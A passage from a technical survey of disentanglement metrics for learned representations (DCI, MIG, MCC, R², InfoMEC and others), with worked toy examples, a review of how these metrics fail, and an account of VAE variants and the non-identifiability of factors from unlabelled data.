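where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest value. The score is the average of 1 − δᵢ over the codes. It is 1 for the aligned and split representations, whose codes each inform about one factor. Each rotated code informs equally about both, so δᵢ = 1 and the score is 0.

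A code with information about only one factor gets a modularity score of 1 however little information it has, so Ridgeway and Mozer paired modularity with a separate explicitness score. For each value of each factor, they fit a logistic regression that uses all the codes to separate that value from the rest, then average the areas under the ROC curves. Each area is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example with the value above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The score suits categories better than quantities like position, because a linear classifier makes only a single cut. It can separate the discs furthest to the right from the rest, but it can't separate those in the middle from those on both sides.

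Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, combined the three properties in a set of scores called InfoMEC, for modularity, explicitness and compactness. They start by dividing each entry of the matrix by the entropy of its factor, so NMIₖᵢ = I(zₖ; cᵢ)/H(zₖ) is the share of the uncertainty about zₖ that code cᵢ removes. They also drop inactive codes, which barely vary over the data.

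InfoM, the modularity part, asks what share of a code's total information concerns its main factor, and rescales the average share so that an even spread gives 0:

InfoM = [(1/L) Σᵢ (maxₖ NMIₖᵢ / Σₖ NMIₖᵢ) − 1/K] / (1 − 1/K)

InfoC, the compactness part, swaps the roles of codes and factors:

InfoC = [(1/K) Σₖ (maxᵢ NMIₖᵢ / Σᵢ NMIₖᵢ) − 1/L] / (1 − 1/L)

The split representation has an InfoM of 1. Its two position codes each hold half of the total for A, and one code holds all of the total for B, so the largest shares average 0.75 and InfoC = (0.75 − 1/3)/(2/3) ≈ 0.63. Hsu and colleagues chose shares over gaps because a gap ignores every entry after the second largest.

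InfoE, the explicitness part, is the fraction by which a linear predictor's loss on a factor falls when its input is all the codes together instead of a constant. For categorical factors, the predictor is a logistic regression. For continuous factors, InfoE is the R² of a linear regression, so it equals 1 for all three disc representations.

Even scores for the same property can give different values for the same code. Suppose there are three factors with equal entropy, and a code has normalised information of 1, 0.5 and 0 about them. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity is 1 − 0.25/2, or about 0.88. MIG-sup is 0.5. InfoM is (0.67 − 0.33)/0.67, which is also 0.5, although the two would differ if the third entry rose. The entropy formula that DCI uses would give 0.42. A modularity of 0.8 in one paper may therefore describe a more entangled representation than 0.6 in another.

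A single trained network can also score much higher on explicitness than on modularity. On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, Hsu and colleagues measured an InfoM of 0.41 and an InfoE of 0.98 for an ordinary autoencoder. A linear predictor could recover the factors from the codes almost perfectly, but the factors were spread over the codes much as in the rotated representation. Their method, which restricts each code to a few learned values, raised InfoM to 0.95, with an InfoE of 0.99.

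### Training a predictor

The simplest predictor-based score is SAP, short for separated attribute predictability. For each pair of factor and code it fits a linear regression that predicts the factor from that code alone, and enters the resulting R² in the matrix. For categorical factors it uses the accuracy of a classifier. The score is then the average gap between the best and second-best code for each factor:

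SAP = (1/K) Σₖ (Sₖ,best − Sₖ,second)

SAP thus measures compactness, as MIG does. Each rotated code explains half the variance of A and half that of B, so every gap is 0. In the split representation, each position code alone explains 73% of the variance of A, so the gap for position is 0. The gap for brightness is 1, and SAP, the average of the two gaps, is 0.5.

DCI, from Eastwood and Williams, scores their three criteria separately, giving disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I). A lasso (a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero) or a random forest (an average of many decision trees) is trained to predict each factor from all the codes at once. Each code cᵢ then gets an importance Rᵢₖ for predicting each factor zₖ. This is the absolute value of the code's weight in the lasso, or the amount by which splits on the code improve the forest's predictions.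 The importances for each factor are scaled to sum to 1.

D looks at how each code spreads its importance over the factors. With Pᵢₖ = Rᵢₖ / Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ, the score of one code is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ log_K Pᵢₖ,

which is 1 minus the entropy of the spread, measured in logarithms to base K so that an even spread over all factors gives 0. The overall D is a weighted average, Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, where ρᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ Rᵢₖ is the code's share of the total importance. Codes that help with nothing therefore have no effect on D.

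C looks at how each factor spreads over the codes, with logarithms to base L:

Cₖ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢₖ log_L Rᵢₖ

The overall C is the unweighted average over the factors. I is 1 minus the average prediction error. Eastwood and Williams originally reported the error itself, so lower values were better.

In the rotated representation, A = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and B = (c₁ − c₂)/√2. All the weights have the same size, so every importance is 1/2 and D = C = 0. The predictions are exact, so I = 1.

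In the split representation, A = c₁ − c₂ and B = c₃, which gives these importances:

| Code | For position A | For brightness B |
|---|---|---|
| How far right | 1/2 | 0 |
| How far left | 1/2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0 | 1 |

Every row has only one non-zero entry, so D = 1. The column for A has entropy log 2, while an even spread over three codes would have entropy log 3. Completeness for position is therefore

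C_A = 1 − log 2 / log 3 = 1 − 0.693/1.099 ≈ 0.37.

Completeness for brightness is 1, and the average is C ≈ 0.68. Completeness also depends on the base of the logarithm. If the encoder had seven more codes that never changed, position would still take two codes, but C_A would rise to 1 − log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.70.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, added two scores, explicitness (E) and size (S). They were concerned with how powerful a predictor must be to use the codes. Noisy copies of the factors are easy to use but never allow exact predictions, whereas raw pixels can allow nearly exact predictions if the predictor is powerful. The informativeness score (I) records the best result that any predictor reaches, so it can't show how much power was needed.

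To compute E, one trains predictors of increasing capacity κ₁, …, κ_T and plots the loss of each. Capacity might be the depth of the trees in a forest or the number of extra parameters in a neural network. If ℓ_t is the loss at capacity κ_t and ℓ_min the lowest loss reached with these codes, the area between the curve and the line at ℓ_min is

area = Σₜ [(ℓₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)/2 − ℓ_min] (κₜ − κₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs up to the capacity at which the loss is lowest. Explicitness compares this area with the triangle that a steady, straight-line improvement would produce:

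E = 1 − area / [½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_baseline − ℓ_best)]

Here ℓ_baseline is the loss of a predictor that ignores the codes, and ℓ_best is the lowest loss this type of predictor could have, often 0. With capacities 0, 1 and 2 and a baseline loss of 1, losses of 1, 0.5 and 0 give an area equal to the triangle's area, so E = 0. Losses of 1, 0.1 and 0 give an area of 0.6, so E = 0.4. If the weakest predictor already has the lowest loss, the area is 0 and E = 1. This is the case for all three disc representations when the weakest predictor is linear. A curve that stays high and drops only at the end gives a negative E.

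Size, S = K/L, is the number of factors divided by the number of codes. It is 1 for the aligned and rotated representations and 2/3 for the split one. Eastwood and colleagues report it because extra codes tend to improve the other scores. They tested this on MPI3D, a dataset of about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven labelled factors. An autoencoder with 5 codes had I = 0.75, and one with 10 codes had I = 0.99. Increasing the number of codes from 10 to 500 hardly changed I but raised E from 0.72 to 0.93.

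Results on the same data set show that E and D measure different properties. With neural-network predictors, an ordinary variational autoencoder had D = 0.15 and E = 0.71, and a β-VAE had D = 0.46 and E = 0.74. The β-VAE was much more modular, but the factors were only slightly easier to decode from it. E also depends on the type of predictor. A linear mixture of the true factors had E = 1.0 with neural networks and 0.72 with random forests, presumably because each split in a tree uses only one code.

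Eastwood and colleagues also tested whether E predicts how useful a representation is. Across 30 representations of MPI3D, E correlated at 0.96 with the average performance of linear predictors on 14 further tasks. This is weaker support than it sounds, because each task was to predict either a weighted sum of the factors or whether one factor passed a threshold, which is close to what E measures.

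### Matching codes to factors

MCC pairs each factor with a different code and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs, choosing the pairing that makes the average as high as possible:

MCC = (1/K) max over pairings π of Σₖ |corr(zₖ, c_π(k))|

If there are more codes than factors, the surplus codes stay unpaired.

Each rotated code has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with each of A and B, so either pairing gives an MCC of about 0.71. In the split representation, brightness has a correlation of 1 with its code. Position can be paired with only one of its two codes. "How far right" has a covariance of 1/2 with A and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, so the correlation is 0.5/√0.341 ≈ 0.86. The MCC is the average of 0.86 and 1, or about 0.93.

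An MCC of 0.71 is therefore a poor result here, although it would seem fairly good on most scales. The corresponding D and C are both 0.

The linear-probe R² does no pairing. One fits a linear regression from all the codes to each factor and computes the share of the factor's variance that the regression explains:

R²ₖ = 1 − E[(zₖ − ẑₖ)²] / Var(zₖ)

The reported score is usually the average over the factors. It is 1 for all three representations, because all three are explicit.

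Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear independent component analysis and on causal representation learning, which looks for factors with causal relations to one another. MCC was the most common measure, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in 9 and DCI in 2. None used MIG. This literature and the work on image models therefore have few scores in common.

The table collects the values for the disc.

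| Score | Aligned | Rotated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE, FactorVAE | 1 | 0.5 (chance) | 1 |
| IRS | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Modularity (Ridgeway and Mozer) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| InfoM | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| InfoC | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| InfoE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAP | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DCI disentanglement (D) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DCI completeness (C) | 1 | 0 | 0.68 (A: 0.37, B: 1) |
| Informativeness (I), explicitness (E) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
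| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Linear-probe R² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### What a perfect score implies

A score can check an identifiability theorem only if it tolerates exactly the transformations that the theorem allows, known as its equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues match the common measures to the three standard classes:

- MCC with ordinary (Pearson) correlation tests recovery up to permutation and rescaling.
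- MCC with Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, also tolerates a nonlinear change of each factor, provided the change preserves or reverses the order of its values.
- R² tests recovery up to affine mixing. It can't tell mixed codes from aligned ones.

Another representation, whose codes are the cubes of the factors, B³ and A³, shows the difference. If A is standard normal, its correlation with A³ is 3/√15 ≈ 0.77, and the square of that correlation is 0.6.

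| Codes | MCC, Pearson | MCC, Spearman | Linear R² | D and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2B; 3A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B³; A³ | 0.77 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (A+B)/√2; (A−B)/√2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |

The cubed codes score almost as badly as the rotated ones on Pearson MCC and much worse on R², even though each cubed code depends on a single factor. A paper that proves recovery up to affine mixing should therefore report R², and one that proves recovery of single factors should report MCC. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC for its theorem about individual factors and R² for its theorem about whole subspaces.

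DCI doesn't correspond to one class, but combinations of its scores do. Eastwood and colleagues proved the following for representations with as many codes as factors:

- If D = C = I = E = 1, the codes match the factors up to permutation and sign, once all variables have variance 1. This is the same as permutation and rescaling.
- If D = C = I = 1, they match up to permutation and an invertible change of each factor.
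- If I = E = 1, they match up to an invertible linear transformation.

C = 1 means that each factor is predicted from exactly one code, and D = 1 means that no code helps predict more than one factor. If there are as many codes as factors, the importance matrix must therefore be a permutation matrix. I = 1 means that the predictor recovers the factors exactly, and E = 1 means that a linear predictor is enough to do so. The cubed codes satisfy the second condition but not the first, and the rotated codes satisfy only the third.

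The results involving E assume that the weakest predictor is linear. Those involving D and C also require a code's importance to be zero exactly when the predictor does not use that code. Random-forest importances meet this condition. For predictors without built-in importances, such as neural networks, Eastwood and colleagues used SAGE, which estimates each code's average contribution to accuracy. SAGE may violate the condition, because the contribution of a code that helps on some observations and hurts on others can average out to zero.

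Measured scores seldom equal 1, and the theorems support no definite conclusion about a D of 0.9. Eastwood and colleagues suggest looking at which scores are furthest below 1. If E is low and the others are high, the codes are probably nonlinear versions of single factors. If D and C are low while I and E are high, the factors are probably mixed linearly.

### Known factors

All the scores described here require the true factor values, or at least a way of holding chosen factors fixed. Most studies therefore use synthetic images, because the program that draws them also supplies the labels. Carbonneau and colleagues reviewed only supervised scores of this kind because very few others exist. Without labels, researchers usually change one code at a time, decode the results and look at the images. Kim and Mnih considered this slow and too subjective for comparing methods, but at the time they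 saw no alternative for unlabelled data. They hoped that supervised scores would serve as a standard for testing unsupervised ones.

The number of labelled observations need not be large. Carbonneau and colleagues scored random linear mixtures of eight factors and found that 1,000 observations gave a fair estimate for all but two of the scores they compared. The exceptions were Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score and a variant of the FactorVAE score that fixes every factor except one. That variant needs many observations that agree on seven factors. The list of factors is a harder requirement, because someone has to decide what to label before computing any of these scores.

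| Score | Property it targets | Data needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Modularity | Pairs of observations that share one factor value | 1/K (chance) to 1 |
| FactorVAE | Modularity | Batches that share one factor value | 1/K (chance) to 1 |
| IRS | Modularity, in the worst case | Observations with chosen combinations of factor values | 0 to 1 |
| MIG | Compactness | Factor values, usually binned | 0 to 1 |
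| Modularity (Ridgeway and Mozer) | Modularity | Factor values, usually binned | 0 to 1 |
| Explicitness (Ridgeway and Mozer) | Explicitness | Values of discrete factors | 0.5 (chance) to 1 |
| InfoM, InfoE, InfoC | Modularity, explicitness, compactness | Factor values | 0 to 1 each |
| SAP | Compactness | Factor values | 0 to 1 |
| DCI: D, C, I | Modularity, compactness, information content | Factor values and a trained predictor | 0 to 1 each |
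| DCI-ES: E | Explicitness | Factor values and predictors of several capacities | −1 to 1 |
| DCI-ES: S | Size of the representation | Numbers of factors and codes | Above 0; 1 if the numbers are equal |
| MCC | One-to-one match of codes and factors | Factor values | 0 to 1 |
| Linear-probe R² | Explicitness; recovery up to affine mixing | Factor values | 0 to 1; can be negative on new data |

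## When do the measures give the wrong answer?

The worked values for the disc assume independent factors, exact estimates and unlimited data. Few real evaluations meet these conditions, and when they don't, a disentangled representation can score too low or an entangled one too high. Such errors are hard to spot with a trained encoder because nobody knows the correct score, so researchers who test the measures build the codes by hand.

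### High scores for good codes, low scores for bad ones

A usable score should be high for every representation that has the property it targets, and low for every representation that lacks it. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, checked five scores against these requirements. They tested BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI disentanglement (D) as measures of modularity, and SAP and MIG as measures of compactness. Only MIG met both requirements.

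BetaVAE and FactorVAE test whether a classifier can tell which factor the researcher held fixed, and entangled codes can reveal this too. Suppose there are three factors and three codes:

- c₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.5z₃
- c₂ = 0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃
- c₃ = 0.4z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.6z₃

Every code mixes all three factors, but the FactorVAE score is still 1, because fixing each factor zᵢ reduces the variance of cᵢ the most. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores can also be too low. An encoder that records only two of ten factors, each in its own code, mixes nothing. But the BetaVAE classifier can identify only those two factors and is at chance among the other eight, so its accuracy is 0.3.

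D can be low for a code that mostly captures one factor, because the entropy formula gives many small importances a large combined weight. With 11 factors and 11 codes, a code that has 80% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of the others gets a D of 0.60. Ridgeway and Mozer's formula would score the same importances above 0.99. Either value is defensible, since a fifth of the code's importance is on other factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues also describe a case where D is too high because one clean code dominates the weighted average. Their example omits the step that scales each factor's importances to sum to 1, and with that step the high score is about right.

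SAP fails because it fits straight lines. If each code is the 15th power of one factor, the representation is perfectly compact, but SAP is 0.32. Conversely, adding the code z₁²⁵ + z₂²⁵ to clean codes for z₁ and z₂ hardly lowers SAP, because this code is nearly flat except at the ends of the range. (Sepliarskaia and colleagues report 0.98, though an exact calculation gives about 0.9.)

MIG passes because mutual information does not depend on the shape of the relation, but MIG does not test modularity. The proof also assumes that mutual information is computed exactly. In tests with binned data, Almudévar and Ortega found that MIG fell short of 1 even when the factors were independent and the codes were perfectly aligned.

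### Changing one property at a time

Carbonneau and colleagues generated codes from known formulas, in most tests with eight independent factors and 20,000 observations. They first replaced more and more of each code with noise. Most scores fell to about 0 when only noise remained, but D and completeness (C) stayed above 0.3 when the predictor was a lasso, because the few weights that the lasso leaves nonzero by chance look like one-to-one links between codes and factors. Information-based scores could instead be too low, because modest noise moved values into neighbouring bins even though each code still depended on only one factor.

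In the next test, each factor was blended with its neighbour, so that every code contained two factors and every factor affected two codes. The BetaVAE score stayed at 1 even when the blends were equal. BetaVAE scores the rotated disc codes at chance, but with eight factors, fixing one reduces the variation in a pair of codes. The pair is different for each factor, so the classifier learns to recognise it. Some other measures gave these blends a score of 0, the same as for codes that mix all eight factors. DCI gave the two kinds of code different scores.

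The lasso also handled duplicated codes badly. It kept one copy of each code and ignored the rest, so C was 1 whether there were two copies or four. A random forest gave a C of 0.7 with two copies and 0.4 with four. MIG was 0 in both cases.

The last of these tests kept the codes perfect but reduced the number of labelled factors. IRS, MIG-sup and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score all fell, because they score a code for an unlabelled factor as if it were faulty. This is a serious drawback for data from outside simulations, because the labels rarely cover everything that varies in such data.

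These differences affect which model a researcher chooses. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 settings on each of two image data sets and ranked the models by every score. The rankings often differed, even between scores meant to measure the same property. They consider DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, although it is slow and needs careful tuning to avoid overfitting.

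### Correlated factors

Joshi and colleagues went beyond independent factors. They combined several kinds of dependence between factors with nine kinds of hand-built encoder, so any error belonged to the score and not to training. They require four things of a score:

- **Correlation:** the score depends on the encoder, not on how strongly the factors are correlated.
- **Lost factors:** the score is 1 if the encoder recovers everything that varies independently, and below 1 if it misses anything.
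- **Extra codes:** the score does not change if an encoder recovers the same factors equally well with more codes.
- **Noise:** the score is near 0 for codes that contain no information about the factors.

None of the scores they tested meets all four requirements:

| Score | Correlation | Lost factors | Extra codes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| R² | Meets | Partly | Fails | Meets |
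| DCI disentanglement (D) | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| MIG | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly |

The effect of correlation on MCC is easy to calculate. Take the codes A + 0.5B and 0.5A + B, where A and B have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each factor's correlation with its matched code is

(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

MCC is therefore 0.89 when the factors are independent, 0.98 when ρ = 0.8 and 0.999 when ρ = 0.99. The encoder is equally entangled in all three cases. MCC rises because almost any blend of A and B correlates with both as they become nearly the same variable.

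Correlation between factors can bias MCC in either direction. Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC approaches 1 for entangled encoders at extreme correlations, which holds for most mixtures but not all. In the rotated disc representation, the code (A−B)/√2 cancels what the factors have in common, so the representation's MCC falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.63 at ρ = 0.8 and approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1.

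D separates aligned from mixed codes better, but in the tests with ten factors it was almost 0 even for moderate mixing, so a lossless mixture scores as badly as a useless encoder. With five or more factors, MIG fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 even for perfectly aligned codes as the correlation between factors rose to 0.99, because every code became informative about every factor.

R² meets the correlation requirement, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But it is stable only because it gives aligned codes and linear mixtures the same score.

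Almudévar and Ortega dispute the requirement, arguing that the score of a fixed mixture should rise as the factors become more dependent. If nearly all banana-shaped fruits are yellow, a code that mixes shape with colour contains little information beyond shape. Their argument is reasonable if the code will only be used on similar fruit. But the mixture is as harmful as before for someone who expects green bananas or wants to change the colour alone, and a score that does not depend on correlation is then the better guide. Both sides agree that aligned codes should score 1 at any level of dependence. In Almudévar and Ortega's tests, FactorVAE, MIG, SAP and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity all gave such codes less than 1 when dependence was strongest.

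### Lost factors and the resistor circuit

MCC averages only over matched pairs of codes and factors, so it leaves out the unmatched factors when there are fewer codes than factors. In a test with ten independent factors, an encoder that kept only one of them had an MCC of 1. R² was proportional to the number of factors kept, so an encoder that kept three scored about 0.3.

Joshi and colleagues prove that D approaches 1 however many factors the encoder drops, because factors that no code predicts have almost no importance and so no weight. In their experiment, however, D declined steadily as the encoder dropped more factors. A likely reason is that implementations scale each factor's importances to sum to 1, which gives a factor that no code predicts full weight and spreads that weight over irrelevant codes.

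An encoder can omit a factor without losing information if the factors it returns determine the missing one. In the resistor circuit, temperature T and current I determine resistance R and voltage V = IR, so an encoder that returns only T and I keeps all the information. An encoder that returns only T and R loses the current. MCC is 1 for both encoders. The R² score is higher for the first, but it reaches 1 only if the predictor learns to compute V as a product.

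Joshi and colleagues tested both kinds of redundancy with simulated factors. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and D stayed near 1 for an encoder that omitted the redundant factor. When a factor depended jointly on two others, as V does, R² and D fell just as they would for a real loss.

Since several lists of factors describe the circuit equally well, whether an encoder counts as disentangled can depend on which list is used. An encoder that returns R and V is perfectly disentangled if the listed factors are R and V, but if they are T and I, its voltage code is entangled, because voltage depends on both temperature and current.

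Listing all four quantities does not solve the problem. R is a linear function of T, so if an encoder has one code for each quantity, a predictor can use the codes for R and T interchangeably. It may put weight on both, which lowers D even though the representation is flawless. The score then depends partly on the engineer's choice of labels, and collecting more data does not change that.

### More codes than factors

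Features extracted from a language model usually far outnumber the labelled concepts. To imitate this, Joshi and colleagues increased the number of codes while keeping five factors and 1,000 observations. When every code was a linear mixture of the factors, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the individual codes were no purer on average. Presumably, a large set of random mixtures includes a few that depend mainly on one factor, and the predictor relies on those.

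MCC is wrong in the opposite direction, too low, when each factor has its own group of codes. When a factor was stored as its sine and cosine, MCC was about 0.85 because neither code matches the factor exactly, even though the factor is fully recoverable from the two together. With ten codes per factor, each active over a different part of the factor's range, MCC fell to about 0.65. D stayed near 1 in these tests, as it should for a modular representation.

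### Small samples

Random codes can also match factors by chance. In a sample of n observations, the correlation between a random code and a factor is rarely exactly 0. It varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Among m random codes, the largest correlation is about √(2 log m) standard deviations from 0, where log is the natural logarithm. MCC picks the best available code for each factor, so its value on pure noise is roughly

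√(2 log m / n).

Adding factors hardly changes this value, because each one contributes a similar chance match to the average.

With as many codes as factors, Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of about 0.3 on noise when there was one code for every ten samples, and 0.83 when there was one for every two. For ten codes at the same ratios, the formula gives only 0.21 and 0.48. They attribute the gap to the formula's approximations, which are poor for small samples. This can't fully explain the gap, because chance matching among ten codes and ten factors in 20 samples should give an MCC of about 0.4, well below the measured 0.83.

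Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m/n exceeds 0.1, and they point out that language models routinely exceed this. A representation with 4,096 codes (m) and 400 labelled sentences (n) has a ratio of about 10, but the formula gives an MCC on noise of only about 0.20. With 65,536 codes, that would rise to 0.24. The number of samples matters much more than the ratio, because m enters the formula only through its logarithm. Still, an MCC of 0.2 on noise is enough to make a weak match look meaningful.

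With 4,096 codes and 400 samples, a linear regression can fit the labels perfectly even if the codes are noise, so only its accuracy on new samples is informative. When Joshi and colleagues measured R² on new samples, it stayed close to 0 on noise. D was moderately inflated, and it needed about 500 samples to stabilize even with five factors. Evaluations of language models also tend to involve correlated concepts and surplus codes, so several of these errors can occur at once.

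Joshi and colleagues deliberately used only artificial encoders, so how often these errors affect trained networks is unknown. Their study also leaves out discrete factors, which include most linguistic categories, and encoders with random outputs. Its tests of correlation cover only linear dependence. Joshi and colleagues have released their evaluation suite so that others can test more scores and encoders.

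### Baselines and better scores

The simplest remedy is a null baseline. The researcher replaces the codes with random values, keeps the numbers of codes, factors and samples the same, and recomputes every score. An MCC of 0.3 means little if random codes reach 0.25. When an encoder has more codes than factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting several scores and comparing them with those of an encoder that has as many codes as factors.

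Carbonneau and colleagues advise researchers to report scores for each property and each factor separately, because an average can hide opposite trends. Dapueto and colleagues found an example in β-VAEs trained on images of simple shapes with noisy backgrounds. As the penalty on the codes increased, the scores for position kept improving, but those for shape and orientation peaked and then declined.

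Their own score, OMES, also avoids confusion from correlated factors. It uses pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor, so no other factor can be mistaken for the one under study. If a code's values for the two images are strongly correlated across many pairs, the code does not depend on that factor, and if they are weakly correlated, it does. The pairs must come from a simulator or carefully collected images.

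With ordinary labelled data, a statistical test can account for the other factors. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether each code still depends on each factor once all the other factors are known. Their score, T-MEX, counts the code-factor pairs whose result differs from what the researcher expects, so 0 is best. The aligned disc codes pass this kind of test even if position and brightness are correlated, but the rotated codes fail.

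Yao and colleagues tried T-MEX on three encoders that were meant to isolate one of three causally related variables. The table gives averages over 50 simulated data sets:

| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for the target | R² for the other two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Undertrained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

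The mixed code predicts the other two variables less well than the well-trained code does, so it looks purer by that measure. But the well-trained code predicts them only because they are related to its target, and T-MEX correctly ranks it best. T-MEX also tracked the error in Yao and colleagues' estimates of a causal effect when they used each code in place of the hidden variable.

T-MEX is only as reliable as the statistical test it uses. With enough data, even a trivial leak from another factor counts as a full error. T-MEX also gives the wrong answer on the resistor circuit if the list of factors contains all four quantities. Once R, I and V are known, the temperature T cannot vary, so the test finds no dependence between T and a perfect code for it.

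## Can factors be separated from unlabelled data alone?

Labelling factors takes effort, and for many kinds of data nobody knows what to label. Much research in the late 2010s therefore tried to separate factors using observations alone, usually by adding a penalty to a variational autoencoder (VAE). These penalties push the codes towards independence, but independence does not single out the true factors. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can find the factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions. They also found the leading methods unreliable in a large experiment.

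### The VAE and its variants

For each observation x, the encoder of a VAE returns a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for every code cⱼ. During training, the VAE draws each code independently from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from the sampled codes. Let q(c | x) be the distribution of the sampled codes and p(x | c) the decoder's distribution over observations. Training maximises the average over the data of

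E[log p(x | c)] − KL(q(c | x) ‖ p(c)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the sampled codes is from a fixed prior p(c) and is zero only if the two are the same. Under the prior, the codes are usually independent and standard normal. The whole expression is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to x.

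With this prior, each code adds ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) to the divergence. A code with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image adds nothing, but it carries no information. A code that tracks the disc's position A with a noise variance of 0.01 adds about 2.3 on average. Using a code therefore lowers the VAE's loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it adds to the divergence.

Locatello and colleagues compared six variants. In the table, KL is the divergence above, TC is the total correlation of the codes, and β, γ, C and the λs are constants that the researcher sets.

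| Method | Amount subtracted from the reconstruction term |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | KL |
| β-VAE | β · KL, with β > 1 |
| AnnealedVAE | γ · \|KL − C\|, with C rising during training |
| FactorVAE, β-TCVAE | KL + γ · TC |
| DIP-VAE-I | KL + λ₁ Σ Cov(μᵢ, μⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ (Var μᵢ − 1)² |
| DIP-VAE-II | KL + λ₁ Σ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ (Var cᵢ − 1)² |

The covariance sums run over all pairs of different codes.

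The β-VAE increases the penalty on information in the codes. AnnealedVAE limits the amount of information the codes can carry to C, which starts at zero and grows during training. This is meant to make the encoder first represent the factor that most improves reconstruction, then add the others one at a time.

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE start from a decomposition of the divergence. Averaged over the data, it equals

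I(x; c) + KL(q(c) ‖ p(c)),

where q(c) is the distribution of the sampled codes over the whole data set. Raising β therefore pushes the codes towards the independent prior, but it also penalises I(x; c), the information that they carry about the observation. Kim and Mnih considered this second effect neither necessary nor desirable, and penalised only the dependence between the codes. Total correlation measures this dependence:

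TC = KL(q(c) ‖ q(c₁) q(c₂) … q(c_L)).

It is zero exactly when all the codes are independent, and for two codes it is the same as their mutual information.

Computing q(c) exactly would take a pass through the whole data set at every training step. FactorVAE instead trains a second network to distinguish real lists of codes from shuffled lists, in which each code comes from a different image. It then estimates the total correlation from that network's output. β-TCVAE uses a formula that needs only the current batch but gives a biased estimate.

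The DIP-VAE variants penalise only covariances, which are easier to compute. The encoder adds independent noise to each code, which doesn't change the covariance between two codes, so Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) = Cov(μᵢ, μⱼ) for i ≠ j. The variants therefore differ only in whether they keep the variance of the means or of the sampled codes near 1.

### Why independent codes are not enough

The rotated disc codes, (A+B)/√2 and (A−B)/√2, are independent and standard normal, like A and B. Their total correlation is zero and their covariance matrix is the identity, so none of these penalties counts against them.

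The rest of the objective doesn't help either. Take a VAE that has found the aligned codes, rotate the codes after the encoder and rotate them back before the decoder. The reconstructions stay the same. So does the divergence from the prior, because the density of two independent standard normal variables,

exp(−(c₁² + c₂²)/2) / 2π,

depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves. (The usual requirement that the encoder's noise be independent across codes can break this tie, and sometimes it does so in favour of aligned codes.)

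This difficulty affects any method that learns from images alone, not just VAEs. Suppose a second world has the true factors U = (A+B)/√2 and V = (A−B)/√2. Its drawing program first computes A = (U+V)/√2 and B = (U−V)/√2, then draws the disc as before. Both worlds produce the same images with the same probabilities, so the learner cannot tell them apart, however many images it receives. It returns the same encoder in both worlds, and that encoder cannot be aligned with both sets of factors.

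This argument depends on the normal distribution. If position and brightness were uniform, their possible combinations would fill a square, and rotating the square would give a diamond. But a curved transformation can take the place of the rotation. Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues covers any d > 1 independent factors with a probability density. It states that infinitely many invertible functions f leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every output depend on every factor. The proof constructs these functions in four steps:

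1. Replace each factor zⱼ by uⱼ = Fⱼ(zⱼ), where Fⱼ(zⱼ) is the probability that the factor takes a value of at most zⱼ. The new variables are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each uⱼ by nⱼ = Φ⁻¹(uⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The variables are now independent and standard normal.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix Q with no zero entries, r = Qn. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the space without changing distances, so the variables remain independent and standard normal.
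4. Undo the first two steps, fᵢ(z) = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(rᵢ)). Each output then has the distribution of the original factor, and the outputs are still independent.

By the chain rule,

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ = Qᵢⱼ · [pⱼ(zⱼ) / φ(nⱼ)] · [φ(rᵢ) / pᵢ(fᵢ)],

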